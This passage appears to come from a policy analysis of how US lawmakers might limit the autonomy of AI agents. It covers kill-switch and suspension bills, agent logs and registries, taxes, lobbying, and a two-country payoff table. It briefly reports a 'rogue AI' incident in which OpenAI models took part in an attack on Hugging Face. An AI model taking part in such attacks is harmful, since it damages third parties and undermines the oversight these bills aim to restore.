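The bill has not become law. MeriTalk's headline says the senators introduced it, but their own release says only that they announced it. Either way, bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the senators would probably have to start again. Others are suing under existing law. According to Dickinson Wright, Florida's attorney general wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If he wins, the court will have imposed a stricter condition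 on OpenAI than New York's legislature did.

AI companies are lobbying on all of these mechanisms. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in a few weeks, and says it supports federal safety legislation. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports Hawley's complaint that companies want an exemption from antitrust law and a role in writing their own rules.

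### The White House accord and the president's veto

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump calls it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The accord covers companies that build models and chips, but not the insurers and banks that decide how much of an agent's work to review.

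Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules, saying they could slow American technology. His officials have also pressed other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

His opposition will still matter after Democrats take control of Congress in January. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Ending a filibuster, the tactic of delaying a bill indefinitely, takes 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

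A few bills already have Republican support. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Representative Ted Lieu's office. Suspending a model would stop every agent that depends on it, so either bill could sharply reduce total autonomy in an emergency, but neither would reduce it at other times.

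Another Hawley bill, co-sponsored by Blumenthal, comes closer to addressing concerns about the total autonomy of AI agents. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which Roll Call says could include significant damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. Such harm could build up from many individually sensible decisions to use agents. But testing one model is unlikely to reveal it, because it depends on how much work everyone hands over to agents.

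### Taxes and the simple majority

Several senators want to tax AI companies, though not for what their agents do. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public wealth fund. Mark Kelly proposes that technology firms pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of the energy data centres use. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data-centre electricity.

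Faivre and Cen argue that taxes have a political advantage over most regulation. Through a procedure called budget reconciliation, the Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority. The Democrats' 56 seats would be enough, whereas a bill to license agents would need 60 votes.

The advantage is smaller while Trump is president, because he can veto a tax bill too. The Senate's rules also let members strike parts of a reconciliation bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A charge of 40 cents on each unreviewed payment might survive because it would raise money. Rules against sham reviews might be struck, and the charge would be easy to avoid without them.

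Voters are more interested in data centres. They approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres in 2026, and 56 per cent said in one exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from the cost of data centres' electricity. That is more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but senators may have had other reasons to support the bill, which would also change how the government grants permits.

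Electricity is a poor measure of autonomy, so these votes don't show much support for limiting agents. In September, 64 per cent of Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, but someone who agrees might still want her own agent to pay the bills without asking. Data centres are also easier to object to, because neighbours can see them and find their cost on their bills, whereas hardly anyone would notice if an insurer stopped reviewing payments.

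### Who pays and who lobbies

A charge on unreviewed actions would have many determined opponents and few determined supporters, as the example of the ten insurers shows. At 40 cents for each of 33,000 actions a day, the insurers would pay about $4.8 million a year, or $480,000 each, which is enough to justify hiring a lobbyist. The charge would save outsiders about $8.7 million a year in errors. If five million policyholders shared that saving, each would gain about $1.70 a year, too little for most of them to write to their representative.

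Logs and inventories have better prospects because some companies would make money from them. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that use agents, covering tamper-proof logs and a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents". The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. According to Axios, its supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security, and GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, which some identifier schemes rely on.

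The federal cybersecurity agency would help apply the standards across the government. Security agencies have good reason to want an inventory, because they can't stop an agent they don't know about. They don't need a national total. Even so, an insurer that kept good logs for security would find it much easier to report its unreviewed actions if a regulator later asked for them.

Identifiers and registries divide the industry. A platform such as Amazon gains if outside agents must identify themselves, because it can then block them. Goodman thinks independent agents could help people find better deals and get past manipulative designs, which would also benefit the companies that sell those agents. Those companies therefore have little reason to accept registration unless it comes with a right of access, as in Senator Warner's draft.

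Privacy groups may be divided too. The head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Keith's panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. A group that supports strict duties on AI developers could still oppose identifiers that let companies follow a person's agent from site to site. Unions would gain most from limits on actions per supervisor, which oblige employers to keep people involved in the work. But concern about existing jobs also helped defeat the Washington bill that would have capped driverless vehicles, so unions might prefer no agents to a limited number.

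### The argument from rivalry

Many Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee objected to strict rules because of China. Senator Joni Ernst said, "what we don't want to do is fall behind China". A cap on unreviewed actions is especially open to this objection because it would deliberately limit something that makes firms more productive.

Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to impose a cap. A cap would prevent $5 billion of harm at home and cost $3 billion in extra review. A country that imposed one alone would also lose $4 billion of business to the other.

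| | The other country caps | The other country doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **This country caps** | Gains $2 billion | Loses $2 billion |
| **This country doesn't** | Gains $4 billion | No change |

Each country does better without a cap whatever the other does, so neither imposes one, although both would gain $2 billion if both imposed one. An agreement would be hard to enforce because each government would need to know how many actions the other's agents take without review, and no government knows that about its own agents. China's adoption targets give its rivals little reason to expect restraint.

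This is a strong case against a cap on all agent activity, and against limits on software or research that firms can sell abroad. It fails where the business can't move abroad. An American insurer settling windscreen claims, for example, competes mostly with other American insurers. If a country had no business to lose, it would gain $2 billion in this example by imposing the cap alone. China's guidelines also reportedly include mandatory standards for agents in healthcare and public safety, so even a government that wants agents used everywhere can regulate them strictly in a few sectors.

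### A ranking, and what could change it

The table lists mechanisms by how likely governments are to adopt them over the next few years, most likely first. The order is a judgment that gives most weight to what has already passed, then to pending bills and the strength of the likely opposition.

| Mechanism | Record by early December 2026 | Who would pay | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, incident reports and audits for large developers | State laws in New York, Illinois and California, with different duties | The largest developers | State regulators and auditors |
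| Logs and inventories of agents | Pending federal bill, mostly voluntary | Organisations that use agents, starting with federal contractors | Security companies and agencies |
| Liability for hacking by agents | Lawsuits under existing law, and the Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and deployers | Victims and attorneys general |
| Registries of agents | Bills in the US and Estonia, and standards in China | Agent providers and platforms | Independent agent vendors, if they get access |
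| Compulsory review of some decisions in regulated sectors | EU rules for high-risk systems, postponed to December 2027 | Banks, insurers and other deployers | Their customers and the staff who review |
| Charge on unreviewed actions | AI taxes so far fall on other things | Every business that uses agents | The treasury and people whom errors harm |
| Quota on a sector's unreviewed actions | Nearest precedents are limits on driverless vehicles, which US regulators are loosening | Every business that uses agents | Permit holders and existing workers |

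Some governments could adopt compulsory review quickly, because their regulators can require it without a new law. A quota would need a new law, a reliable count, and either the agreement of the firms it restrained or enough votes to overrule them.

An incident can produce a bill within days. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced on 23 July 2026, the same week that OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack on Hugging Face (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act followed in September and the Hawley–Murphy bill in October. Passing a bill takes longer, and by 16 September *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the November elections as essentially gone.

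These bills closely match the hack that prompted them. They propose better security, penalties for hacking and powers to shut down models. If a flaw in a shared model instead made ten insurers' agents send 78,000 wrong payments in a day, regulators would probably first consider confirmations and hourly limits on payments. Hourly limits could then rank above registries.

Large job losses would increase support for taxes more than for any other mechanism. Kelly's fund is partly for workers, and Warner has proposed another to pay for retraining. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has emphasised taxation as a response to AI displacing workers, so at least one company that would have to pay might not object. Staffing rules, including limits on how many actions each supervisor may oversee, would also gain support. But a legislature trying to save jobs might only require a minimum number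 of staff, without ensuring that they had enough time to review the agents' actions.
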